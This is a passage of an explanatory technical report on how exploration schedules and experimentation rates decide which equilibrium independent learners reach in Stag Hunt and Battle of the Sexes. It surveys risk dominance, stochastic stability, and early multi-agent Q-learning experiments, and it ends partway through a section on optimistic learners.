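# How exploration schedules decide which equilibrium independent learners reach in Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes

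## The two games, independent learners and exploration schedules

Equilibrium selection is the problem of which stable outcome players reach when a game has more than one. Game theorists posed it for human players, but it also arises in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. A learning agent has to explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one that has earned the most reward so far, because otherwise it could never discover a better one. When two agents learn side by side, each one's exploration also changes the rewards the other learns from, so it can affect which equilibrium they reach.

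Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, have two agents repeatedly play a game with two stable outcomes. In both runs of the experiment, agent 1 explores a little at first, then a lot, then not at all. Agent 2 does the same in one run, but in the other it starts with a lot of exploration and steadily reduces it to zero. The runs end in different outcomes, even though neither agent is exploring by the end of either run. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the whole path of exploration, not just the final rates. Most theory of learning in games has dealt with whether agents settle down at all. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, observe that researchers know much less about how the design of a learning algorithm affects which equilibrium the agents reach.

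### The payoff tables

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing alone. In the textbook games Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes, two agents do best by matching each other and can match in two ways. The payoffs below are from Leonardos and Piliouras, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

In Stag Hunt, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. A stag takes two hunters. A hare takes one.

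| Stag Hunt | Agent 2: stag | Agent 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent 1: hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, traditionally opera and football. The neutral labels a1 and a2 stand for the two events. Agent 1 would rather meet at a1 and agent 2 at a2, and both get a payoff of zero if they go to different events.

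| Battle of the Sexes | Agent 2: a1 | Agent 2: a2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a1** | 1.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: a2** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each game also has a third, mixed equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. In Stag Hunt, each agent hunts stag with probability 0.6 and earns 1.8 on average. In Battle of the Sexes, agent 1 plays a1 with probability 2/3 and agent 2 plays it with probability 0.4. They earn averages of 0.6 and about 0.67 respectively, less than either would get by accepting the other's preferred equilibrium. Learning tends to move away from these mixed equilibria, but their probabilities mark the border between the two pure outcomes.

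An equilibrium is payoff-dominant when it is at least as good as the other equilibrium for both agents and better for at least one. In Stag Hunt, stag is payoff-dominant because both hunters get 3 from it and only 1.5 from hare. Battle of the Sexes has no payoff-dominant equilibrium, since moving from a1 to a2 lowers agent 1's payoff by 0.5 and raises agent 2's by 1. An observer can therefore call hare a failure in Stag Hunt, while in Battle of the Sexes either equilibrium is a success and the open question is which agent gets the one it prefers.

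Researchers still use both games as test beds. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings in Stag Hunt moved to stag, though some reached hare or the mixed equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, the experimenters looked for the agent that could "induce equilibrium to their advantage". Stag is easier to reach in that paper's Stag Hunt than in the one in the table above, because the mixed equilibrium is at 0.5 rather than 0.6.

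### Risk dominance and switching thresholds

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a different criterion, based on how much agents lose when they are wrong about their partner. For each equilibrium, it multiplies the losses the two agents would each suffer by deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. In Stag Hunt, an agent that deviates from (hare, hare) falls from 1.5 to 0, so the product is 2.25. An agent that deviates from (stag, stag) falls from 3 to 2, so the product is 1. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, even though (stag, stag) gives both agents a higher payoff. In Battle of the Sexes, agent 1 loses 1 point and agent 2 loses 2 by deviating from a2, for a product of 2. The losses from a1 are 1.5 and 1, for a product of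 1.5, so a2 is risk-dominant by a modest margin.

The same payoffs give each agent a switching threshold, which is the probability of the partner's first action (stag, or a1) at which the agent's best reply changes. If agent 2 hunts stag with probability y, agent 1's expected payoff is 3y from stag and 2y + 1.5(1 − y) = 1.5 + 0.5y from hare. The two are equal at y = 0.6, and stag is the better reply above that. The game is symmetric, so agent 2 has the same threshold.

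In Battle of the Sexes the thresholds differ. Agent 1 expects 1.5y from a1 and 1 − y from a2, so a1 is better when y exceeds 0.4. If agent 1 plays a1 with probability x, agent 2 expects x from a1 and 2(1 − x) from a2, so a1 is better for agent 2 only when x exceeds 2/3. The last two columns of the next table show what each action earns against a partner that plays each action with probability 1/2.

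| | Switching threshold | Stag or a1 against a coin-tosser | Hare or a2 against a coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, either agent | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Battle of the Sexes, agent 1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Battle of the Sexes, agent 2 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 1 |

These columns matter for the rest of the report because a partner that explores heavily acts almost like a coin-tosser. In Stag Hunt, a random partner pushes both agents towards hare. In Battle of the Sexes, it pushes agent 1 towards a1 and agent 2 towards a2, a combination that earns both nothing. The coin-toss test and the product rule always agree in symmetric games, but not in Battle of the Sexes. Leonardos and Piliouras remark that risk dominance is less appealing there, because an agent 1 with no idea of its partner's plans does better with a1, whatever the product rule favours.

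The product rule also has a geometric reading. In a square whose sides are x and y, the two agents' probabilities of playing stag, the corner where both exceed 0.6 covers 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the area. Stag is the best reply for each agent there, and learning without exploration raises both probabilities further. The corner where both are below 0.6, from which both agents move to hare, covers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Elsewhere the two best replies conflict, and the outcome depends on details such as which agent adapts faster. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends there. The guaranteed part of hare's basin is therefore 2.25 times as large as that of stag's, which is exactly the ratio of the two products. In Battle of the Sexes the corners cover about 0.27 for a2 and 0.20 for a1, again matching the ratio of the products, 2 to 1.5. Leonardos and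 Piliouras state the equivalent rule that the equilibrium in the second action is risk-dominant exactly when the two thresholds (the coordinates of the mixed equilibrium) add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.2 in Stag Hunt and 1.07 in Battle of the Sexes.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance alone predicts which equilibrium people reach. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled eight earlier Stag Hunt experiments with 970 participants and added a new one. They measured how safe stag is by the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still the best reply. This measure is 0.4 for the table above, and stag is risk-dominant when it exceeds 0.5. People chose stag more often when the measure was higher. But among treatments where it was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag ranged from 0 to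 90 percent by the eighth round, and some groups coordinated perfectly on stag although hare was risk-dominant. For artificial learners, we also have to consider the learning process.

### Independent Q-learners

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two kinds of agent. A joint-action learner observes its partner's actions and estimates the value of every combination of actions, of which a two-by-two game has four. An independent learner estimates only the value of its own two actions from its own rewards. It treats the other agent as part of the environment and may have no information that another agent exists. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games*, note that independent learning is still an important baseline and can often compete with far more elaborate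 methods.

The usual learning rule is Q-learning. For each action a, the agent keeps a number Q(a), its running estimate of what the action pays. After playing a and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each estimate moves toward the latest payoff. This version is "stateless" because the agents face the same payoff table in every round and carry forward only their estimates.

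For example, an agent in Stag Hunt might have α = 0.1 and estimates of 2.0 for stag and 1.7 for hare. It hunts stag, but its partner explores by choosing hare, so the agent's reward is 0. Its new estimate for stag is 2.0 + 0.1 × (0 − 2.0) = 1.8. If the same thing happens again, the estimate drops to 1.62, and the agent now ranks hare above stag.

The estimate for hare stayed at 1.7 because the agent updates only the action it plays. An agent that stops playing stag entirely will also not notice if its partner starts playing it again.

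If the partner hunted stag at a fixed rate y, the agent's estimates for stag and hare would stay close to 3y and 1.5 + 0.5y, the expected payoffs from the threshold calculation. The agent would then learn to hunt stag if y is above 0.6 and hare if it is below. But the partner is also learning, so y changes. Claus and Boutilier point out that each agent therefore faces a nonstationary environment, and the usual guarantee that Q-values converge no longer holds. Albrecht and colleagues describe what tends to happen in a Stag Hunt with slightly different payoffs, where the threshold is 2/3. Early on, both agents choose more or less at random. Each soon finds that stag can yield nothing while hare always yields something, and shifts towards hare, which makes stag even less rewarding for the other.

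### Two rules for exploring

An agent also needs a rule that turns its estimates into choices. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The random pick can also land on that action, so an agent with n actions plays it with probability 1 − ε + ε/n and each of the others with probability ε/n. With two actions and ε = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

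The alternative is the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax, which gives action a the probability

exp(Q(a)/T) / (sum of exp(Q(b)/T) over all actions b)

where T is the temperature. As Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, put it, the agent becomes purely greedy as T goes to 0 and completely random as T goes to infinity. They also let the two agents have different temperatures. Both ε and T are exploration rates: they set how far an agent's choices depart from its best current estimate, and zero means no departure. Their scales differ, though. T is in units of payoff, so doubling every number in the table has the same effect on a trained agent as halving its temperature, whereas ε does not depend on payoffs at all.

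The difference shows in the unlucky stag hunter's probabilities of choosing stag before and after the two failed hunts.

| Estimates (stag, hare) | ε-greedy, ε = 0.2 | Boltzmann, T = 0.1 | Boltzmann, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1.80, 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 1.62, 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The ε-greedy agent ignores the first failure and switches actions after the second. The Boltzmann agents shift gradually, and at T = 1 the agent hardly distinguishes between the actions from the start. Because the Boltzmann rule is smooth, it is easier to describe with differential equations. Their resting points are quantal response equilibria, in which each agent plays a noisy best reply to the other's noisy play. The ε-greedy rule changes abruptly, so it needs other methods. In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, Wunder, Littman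 and Babes (2010) analysed an idealised version with infinitely small learning steps. They proved that in Battle of the Sexes it always converges to one of the two pure equilibria, but not which one.

In Stag Hunt, a partner that estimates a higher value for stag plays it with probability 1 − ε/2, which stays above the 0.6 needed to make stag the better reply only while ε is below 0.8. A partner that estimates a higher value for hare plays stag with probability ε/2, which can never exceed 0.5. Enough exploration can therefore make hare the better reply to a partner that favours stag, but no amount makes stag the better reply to a partner that favours hare.

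In Battle of the Sexes, exploration can unsettle either equilibrium. When both agents favour a1, agent 2 is the one that can switch. It does so if agent 1's ε exceeds 2/3, because agent 1 then plays a1 too rarely for a1 to remain agent 2's best reply. When both favour a2, agent 1 is the one that can switch, if agent 2's ε exceeds 0.8. In each case the exploring agent unsettles the equilibrium it prefers. These thresholds apply to long-run averages against a partner whose behaviour is fixed. With a large learning rate, a short run of bad luck can reverse an agent's ranking of its actions at much lower exploration, as the two failed hunts did.

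### Three schedules, intensity and timing

An exploration schedule sets an agent's exploration rate over time. The simplest schedule keeps the rate constant. Martucci and colleagues explain that this is useful in practice because an agent that never stops exploring can still adapt if its surroundings change. However, the agent will sometimes play actions other than its best one.

Under an explore-then-exploit schedule, the exploration rate starts high and falls to zero. Leonardos and Piliouras lower it linearly, so the rate at time t is P(1 − t/H), where P is the peak rate and H is the length of the run. Many applications keep the rate above zero. In one example, Albrecht and colleagues lower ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 80,000 training steps, then keep it there.

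A one-cycle schedule starts low, rises to a peak around the middle of the run and then falls to zero. Leonardos and Piliouras borrowed the shape from a method for training neural networks that varies the learning rate this way. In the simplest version, the exploration rate rises linearly from zero to P at time H/2, then falls back to zero at the same rate. They got qualitatively the same results with quadratic curves or with several cycles.

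The one-cycle schedule lets experiments examine separately where agents settle and whether they stay there. Exploration starts low, so the agents have time to settle at an equilibrium before it rises. An explore-then-exploit schedule starts with high exploration, which largely erases differences in starting points before the agents settle.

Schedules can differ in intensity, meaning how high the exploration rate peaks. Suppose two ε-greedy agents have settled on stag and then follow the same one-cycle schedule. If the rate peaks at 0.5, each agent still hunts stag at least 75 percent of the time, and stag remains the better reply throughout. If it peaks at 0.9, each hunts stag only 55 percent of the time at the peak, which is below the threshold. The exploration rate stays above 0.8 for about a ninth of the run. Whether the agents switch to hare in that time depends on the number of rounds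 it contains and on the learning rate.

Two schedules with the same peak and end point can still differ in timing, so that one agent raises its exploration first or stops first. If agent 1 follows a one-cycle schedule and agent 2 an explore-then-exploit schedule with the same peak, agent 2 explores more during the first third of the run. After that agent 1 explores more, and throughout the second half its rate is exactly twice agent 2's. Agent 2 is then learning from a noisier partner than agent 1 is. Leonardos and Piliouras found that this asymmetry doesn't change where the pair ends in Stag Hunt, where a high enough rate by either agent sends both to hare, whatever schedule the other follows. In Battle of the Sexes, the outcome depends on both the timing and the intensity of exploration.

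## Rare exploration that never stops: results from economics, 1988 to 1996

The first economic theories of equilibrium selection involved no exploration. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten tried to derive from the payoffs alone which equilibrium fully rational players would expect each other to play. Where payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, they gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects stag in Stag Hunt. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that such theories in effect assume that every player has a complete model of the others' decisions, so no player is ever unsure what its partner will do.

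Around 1990 some economists tried the opposite approach, with agents that know very little. These agents usually take the best reply to what others did recently, but now and then they do something else at random. Economists call these random choices mutations, mistakes or experiments. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the approach in 1990, and two 1993 papers turned it into a general method for choosing among equilibria: *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*. The agents explore at a constant rate, and the theory describes what happens when that rate is set closer and closer to zero, but never at zero.

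### Counting experiments in Stag Hunt

Kandori, Mailath and Rob modelled a population rather than a fixed pair. For example, ten agents might play Stag Hunt in every period, each against all the others. Each agent plays the best reply to the population's play in the previous period, except that with a small probability ε it takes the other action. Bergin and Lipman (1996) explain the argument with a model like this one in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*.

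If nobody experiments, the population stays forever at all-stag or all-hare. Now let one agent in an all-stag population try hare. Ninety percent of the population still hunts stag, which is well above the switching threshold of 0.6, so in the next period everyone's best reply is stag and the stray agent comes back. To bring the share of stag hunters down to the threshold, 40 percent of the agents must try hare in the same period. To get from all-hare to all-stag, 60 percent must try stag in the same period. (At exactly 0.6 an agent is indifferent. For simplicity, suppose it then follows the experimenters.)

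Agents experiment independently, so four particular agents experiment together with probability ε⁴, and six with probability ε⁶. In both cases there are 210 ways to choose the experimenters, so each probability is multiplied by 210. When ε is small, the population therefore leaves stag about 1/ε² times as often as it leaves hare.

| Experiment rate ε | Average wait to leave stag | Average wait to leave hare | Share of time at hare |
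|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 periods | 6,800 periods | 98.9% |
| 0.01 | 500,000 periods | 4.9 billion periods | 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 4.8 billion periods | 4.8 quadrillion periods | 99.9999% |

An outcome is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as ε goes to zero. Only hare is stochastically stable. The starting point makes no difference, because experiments can eventually move the population from any state to any other. The method was attractive because it gives a single long-run prediction, whereas either outcome can last forever without experiments.

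In symmetric two-by-two coordination games, the method always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which the population leaves only if more than half its members switch actions. The payoff from a successful stag hunt affects the selection only by changing the threshold. Raising that payoff from 3 to above 3.5 would lower the threshold below 0.5 and make stag stochastically stable.

### Whose experiments end an equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes

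The two roles in Battle of the Sexes have different payoffs, so experiments must be counted separately for each role. In Young's 1993 model, agents best-reply to a sample of others' past actions, so experiments don't have to happen all at once. They only need to fill a large enough part of one agent's sample, and they can come from the same agent over several rounds. The counting argument therefore also works for a fixed pair of agents who remember recent play.

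Suppose each agent samples 15 of its partner's recent actions, and everyone has been playing a1. Agent 2 switches to a2 once a1 makes up less than 2/3 of its sample, so five contrary actions by agent 1 bring it to the point of switching. Agent 1 is more attached to a1, and it would take nine contrary actions by agent 2 to bring it to the same point. If everyone has been playing a2 instead, six experiments by agent 2 suffice to move agent 1, while moving agent 2 would take ten by agent 1. As shares of the sample, the requirements are:

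| | Agent 1 experiments, agent 2 switches | Agent 2 experiments, agent 1 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a1 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Leaving a2 | 2/3 | 0.4 |

When experiments are rare, almost every departure from an equilibrium follows the route that needs the fewest experiments. Experiments must make up a third of a sample to leave a1 and 40 percent to leave a2, so a2 is stochastically stable. In a sample of 15, the difference is only one experiment.

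*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) gives a formula that yields the same fractions. For an agent to abandon equilibrium i for equilibrium k, the share of contrary play it must see is its payoff at i divided by the sum of its payoffs at i and k. For agent 2 at a1, that is 1/(1 + 2). The less an agent earns at the current equilibrium relative to the alternative, the easier it is to move. Agent 2 earns half of its best payoff at a1, while agent 1 earns two thirds of its best payoff at a2, so agent 2 is easier to move from a1 than agent 1 is from a2.

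Young illustrates this with a stylised model of property in marriage. Husbands and wives can settle on sole ownership by either spouse, which pays 5 to the owner and 1 to the other, or on joint ownership, which pays 3 to each. The population can move from sole to joint ownership if a quarter of one side experiments, but can move back only if three eighths do, so joint ownership is stochastically stable. Young proves more generally that in games where agents get nothing unless they agree, the stochastically stable outcomes are efficient and come close to maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied group.

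In both of the easier routes out of an equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes, the agent that loses by the change does the experimenting, as with heavy ε-greedy exploration. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, explain why this holds for a wide class of such games. It takes fewer deviations to draw the other side towards an outcome it prefers than to push it into one it likes less.

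### Blume's log-linear rule

In the models so far, an agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. In Lawrence Blume's 1993 model, an agent makes a mistake less often the more payoff it would lose. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) gives the formula, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to expected payoffs instead of learned estimates. The rule is called log-linear because the logarithm of the odds between the two actions is proportional to the difference in their payoffs.

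An agent loses 1 point by trying hare in an all-stag population and 1.5 by trying stag in an all-hare population. At T = 0.1, an agent makes the first mistake about once in 22,000 choices and the second about once in 3.3 million. The loss from each further deviation shrinks as the population approaches the threshold. Staudigl measures how hard an equilibrium is to leave by adding up the losses along the path out with the smallest total loss. In a large population where one agent revises its choice at a time, this sum per agent is 0.2 for stag and 0.45 for hare. Hare is again favored, by the same ratio of 2.25 as under the product rule.

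In Battle of the Sexes, with equally large populations in the two roles, the rule still selects a2, but agents in role 1 now cause the departures from both a1 and a2. The smallest total loss that ends a1 is 0.5, when a third of the agents in role 1 lose 1.5 each. The smallest total loss that ends a2 is about 0.67, when two thirds of the agents in role 1 lose 1 each. Agents in role 2 could end a2 with fewer deviations, but each would lose 2, for a total of 0.8.

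### Bergin and Lipman: when experiment rates differ

Kandori, Mailath and Rob assumed that agents experiment at the same rate whatever the population is doing. Bergin and Lipman thought this hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of mutations as experimentation. Agents have little reason to try anything else when everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game, but if the population is stuck at the worse equilibrium, they might experiment in the hope of reaching the better one.

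Their example has different payoffs from the Stag Hunt used here but the same threshold of 0.6, so the calculation carries over. Suppose agents experiment at rate ε when hare is the best reply, but at the lower rate εᵃ, with a above 1, when stag is. In a population of ten, the probability of leaving stag is then proportional to ε⁴ᵃ, and the probability of leaving hare is proportional to ε⁶. Stag is harder to leave whenever a exceeds 3/2. With ε = 0.01 and a = 2, the population spends about 99.99 percent of its time at stag, whereas equal rates favor hare.

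Their theorem is much more general. It covers any process in which a finite population adjusts its behaviour. For any long-run distribution that the process could have without experiments, there are experiment rates, varying from state to state, that lead to that distribution as the rates fall to zero. In a coordination game, suitable rates can select either strict equilibrium (one where each agent has a single best reply), or any division of time between the two. The theorem's conditions are mild. Experiments must make every state reachable from every other, their effects must fade smoothly as the rates fall to zero, and the rate in a given state must affect only departures from that state. If nothing restricts how the rates vary, adding experiments does not narrow down the predictions.

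The reversal requires the experimentation rate at stag to shrink faster than the rate at hare. If the rate at stag is a fixed fraction of the rate at hare, the limit is still hare, but agents can spend most of their time at stag when the rates are small but positive. Suppose the fraction is a tenth. In the population of ten, agents spend nearly 99 percent of their time at stag when ε = 0.1 at hare, divide their time about equally when ε = 0.01, and spend about 99 percent of it at hare when ε = 0.001.

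The same reasoning applies when exploration rates differ between agents instead of between states. In Battle of the Sexes under Young's sampling rule, suppose agent 2 experiments at rate ε and agent 1 at the lower rate ε^1.5. Leaving a1 through agent 1's experiments is now as unlikely as filling half a sample with experiments at rate ε, while leaving a2 still takes 40 percent of a sample. The stochastically stable outcome therefore changes from a2 to a1. Agent 1 gets its preferred equilibrium by exploring less, because its own experiments were the most likely way for play to leave that equilibrium.

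### Which restrictions are plausible?

Bergin and Lipman also offered a more hopeful reading of their theorem, that economists need a better account of why agents experiment. Such an account, they wrote, might justify some restrictions on the experimentation rates and rule out others. One candidate comes from the game theorist Roger Myerson, who argued in 1978 that the more payoff a mistake loses, the faster it should become rare. Blume's rule has this property.

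Plausible restrictions can favour different equilibria, however. If agents experiment less when they are doing well, stag is favoured, because stag hunters earn the most. If they experiment less when a mistake would lose them more, hare is favoured, because an agent loses more payoff by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium than from the stag equilibrium. Predicting the equilibrium therefore requires knowing what makes agents explore, as well as knowing that they rarely do.

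Naidu and colleagues proposed restricting which actions agents try. They argued that people in economic conflicts, such as employers locking out workers who demand too much, do not accidentally try arrangements that would leave them worse off if everyone adopted them. Under this restriction, only agent 2 experiments at a1 in Battle of the Sexes, and only agent 1 experiments at a2. Experiments must then make up 60 percent of a sample for play to leave a1, and two thirds for it to leave a2. The equilibrium a2 is still selected, but the agents that start a change are now the ones that gain from it.

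With more than two possible outcomes, the type of experiment can change which one is selected. In the paper's example, the two sides can agree on payoffs of (5, 60), (12, 20) or (36, 1). Random experiments select (12, 20), where each side gets a third of its best possible payoff. Intentional experiments select (5, 60), where the product of the payoffs is largest.

Naidu and colleagues found that intentional experiments also reverse the advantage of exploring less. The side that experiments more often does better because its experiments push only towards outcomes it prefers. Independent learners that use the ε-greedy or Boltzmann rule do not aim their exploration this way, so random experiments model them more closely.

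### The waiting-time objection

Stochastic stability describes shares of time over an unlimited future. At ε = 0.001, the population of ten spends 99.9999 percent of its time at hare in the long run, but if it starts at stag, it stays there for an average of 4.8 billion periods. Lowering the experiment rate makes the long-run prediction more certain but slower to come true. The wait also grows with population size. With 100 agents, it takes an average of about 340 trillion periods to leave stag even at a rate of 0.1, so the starting point decides the outcome over any realistic horizon.

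The wait depends heavily on who interacts with whom. Suppose the 100 agents sit in a circle, all hunting stag, and each responds only to its two neighbours. If two adjacent agents try hare in the same period, each sees only half its neighbours hunting stag, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so both stick with hare. The agents on either side of them see the same mixture and switch too, and hare spreads around the circle by two agents per period. At ε = 0.01, some adjacent pair experiments together about once every 100 periods. Two adjacent stag hunters in an all-hare circle go back to hare. The wait can therefore be short, but predicting the outcome of a run of limited length requires knowing how quickly agents leave an equilibrium as well as which equilibrium is favoured in the long run.

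The theory also requires that exploration never stop. Bergin and Lipman report that Blume, in a 1995 paper, let the experiment rate in a state fall quickly as visits to that state accumulated. Several long-run outcomes then became possible, because the states the population happened to visit early became very hard to leave.

Crawford found a similar pattern in people, using experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which groups played coordination games resembling Stag Hunt, usually for only ten periods. Each participant chose one of seven levels of effort, and the payoff depended on that choice and on either the lowest or the median effort in the group. Most groups soon settled at an equilibrium. Crawford fitted a learning model to the data and estimated that the participants' uncertainty about each other started high and fell steadily to zero, after which their play stopped changing.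 The early uncertainty had lasting effects because it pushed play in a direction that depended on the rules and the size of the group. The same rules could lead to different final outcomes, with probabilities that depended on how the early rounds went.

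## First experiments with decaying exploration, 1998 to 2007

The counting arguments of the 1990s assume that agents experiment at a constant rate forever. Reinforcement learners usually explore a lot at first and less over time, so those arguments do not apply to them directly. In 1998 Claus and Boutilier tested pairs of such learners, which used Q-learning and followed the Boltzmann rule with a falling temperature.

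All their games were common-interest games, in which both agents receive the same reward in every cell of the payoff table. Unlike in Battle of the Sexes, the agents agree on which outcome is best and only have to find it. Stag Hunt is similar in that both hunters rank the stag equilibrium first, but it is not quite a common-interest game because a lone stag hunter gets 0 while its partner gets 2.

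In the simplest game, each agent has two actions, and both get 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Independent learners soon learned to match, and over 100 runs they reached each equilibrium about half the time. Joint-action learners, which observe their partner's actions, did only slightly better. They estimate the value of each of their own actions by weighting the values of the four action combinations by how often their partner has played each action. This estimate is close to the average an independent learner calculates from its rewards alone.

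### The penalty and climbing games

Two games with three actions each were harder, and they became standard tests. Each cell shows the reward that both agents receive.

| Penalty game | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | k | 0 | 10 |

| Climbing game | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
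| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the penalty game, the best outcomes are (a, a) and (c, c), which give each agent 10. If one agent plays a and the other plays c, both receive the penalty k, which is zero or negative. The equilibrium (b, b) gives only 2, but playing b never risks the penalty. Against a partner that picks at random, a and c each earn (10 + k)/3 on average and b earns 2/3, so b looks best once k is below −8. At k = −100, a and c each earn −30 on average.

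Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k from 0 to −100 and ran each setting 100 times. The larger the penalty, the less often joint-action learners reached one of the two best equilibria, and independent learners showed the same general pattern. Early random play made actions a and c look bad, so both agents moved to b, and each agent's choice of b then reinforced the other's. With a small penalty, chance matches with a partner were more likely to make an agent rate a or c highly.

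In the climbing game, c is the only action with a positive average reward against a partner who plays at random. The learners started at a temperature of 10,000, which makes early play almost uniform, and soon settled on (c, c). That is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b. After agent 1 learned to switch, agent 2 learned that b now gave 7 and switched too. The pair stayed at (b, b) and never reached (a, a), where the reward is 11, because an agent that switches to a alone gets −30.

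Claus and Boutilier also stated a convergence theorem for both kinds of learner. If agents try every action infinitely often, their learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and exploration fades to zero, the probability that they play some equilibrium approaches 1. As in Young's model, agents leave an equilibrium only after many exploratory moves close together, which become less likely as exploration fades. The theorem does not specify which equilibrium the agents reach. In practice, fading exploration also slows every step from a bad outcome towards a better one.

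For joint-action learners they proposed more optimistic exploration, in which an agent could rate each action by the best reward it would bring if the partner matched it. This failed in the penalty game because actions a and c then looked equally good, and nothing led the agents to choose the same one. Weighting the best reward by the estimated chance of a match fixed the problem, and in a small experiment agents using this weighting reached a best equilibrium every time. The method requires seeing the partner's actions, and they thought little could be done for independent learners.

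### How a partner's exploration lowers the value of stag

An action that needs coordination earns less while the partner explores, and an independent learner cannot tell this temporary loss from a permanent one. A later survey, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012), uses "alter-exploration" for the disturbance that one agent's exploration causes in another's learning. The resulting pull towards actions that do tolerably well with any partner is known as relative overgeneralisation.

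To illustrate the mechanism with two actions, suppose two ε-greedy learners play Stag Hunt and lower ε from 1 to 0. The table gives the expected payoffs of stag and hare at different points in the decay, depending on which action the partner currently ranks first.

| ε | Partner ranks stag first: stag / hare | Partner ranks hare first: stag / hare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 / 1.75 | 1.50 / 1.75 |
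| 0.9 | 1.65 / 1.78 | 1.35 / 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 / 1.80 | 1.20 / 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 / 1.88 | 0.75 / 1.63 |
| 0 | 3.00 / 2.00 | 0.00 / 1.50 |

Until ε falls below 0.8, hare has the higher expected payoff whichever action the partner ranks first. A slow decay therefore gives both agents time to learn hare before stag could become the better choice. By the time ε falls below 0.8, each agent's partner ranks hare first, so further decay lowers the expected payoff of stag.

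An agent that has learned to prefer hare rarely switches to stag by luck. At ε = 0.5, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates of 0.75 for stag and 1.63 for hare would need five successful stag hunts in a row to rank stag higher. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, so this happens in about one in a thousand sets of five attempts.

Initial estimates can change the result. If the estimates for stag and hare start at the same value, hare's is higher on average from the first try onwards. If each agent instead starts with the best payoff each action can bring, 3 for stag and 2 for hare, stag's estimate stays higher for a while. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ε near 1, it does so on average for about 15 tries of each action, or 30 rounds. If ε drops well below 0.8 within that time, both agents still rank stag first, and stag has become the better reply. With a learning rate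 of 0.01, they have about 320 rounds. The result therefore depends on how fast ε decays relative to how fast the agents learn.

Fast decay can also lock in a ranking of the two actions that arose by chance. Hunting stag pays either 3 or 0, so an agent's estimate of its value swings widely. Against a partner who chooses between stag and hare with equal probability, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 ranks stag first about a quarter of the time, even though hare pays more on average. With a learning rate of 0.01, this falls to about 1 percent. Slow decay with a small learning rate is good practice for a single agent in a fixed environment, but here it makes hare almost certain.

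Slower decay need not hurt in every game, however. In *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2007), plain Q-learners played the climbing game while the temperature fell by 1 percent per round, and 12 percent of runs ended at (a, a). In *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005), the temperature fell by 0.05 percent per round, and 46 percent of runs ended there. The 2005 experiment also used a learning rate half as large, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the schedule.

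### Learners that discount low rewards

If low rewards during early learning mostly reflect a partner's exploration, an agent might do better to discount them. In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller used an extreme form of this idea in optimistic learners, which remember only the highest reward each action has brought. In Stag Hunt, such an agent learns that stag is worth 3 after one joint stag hunt.

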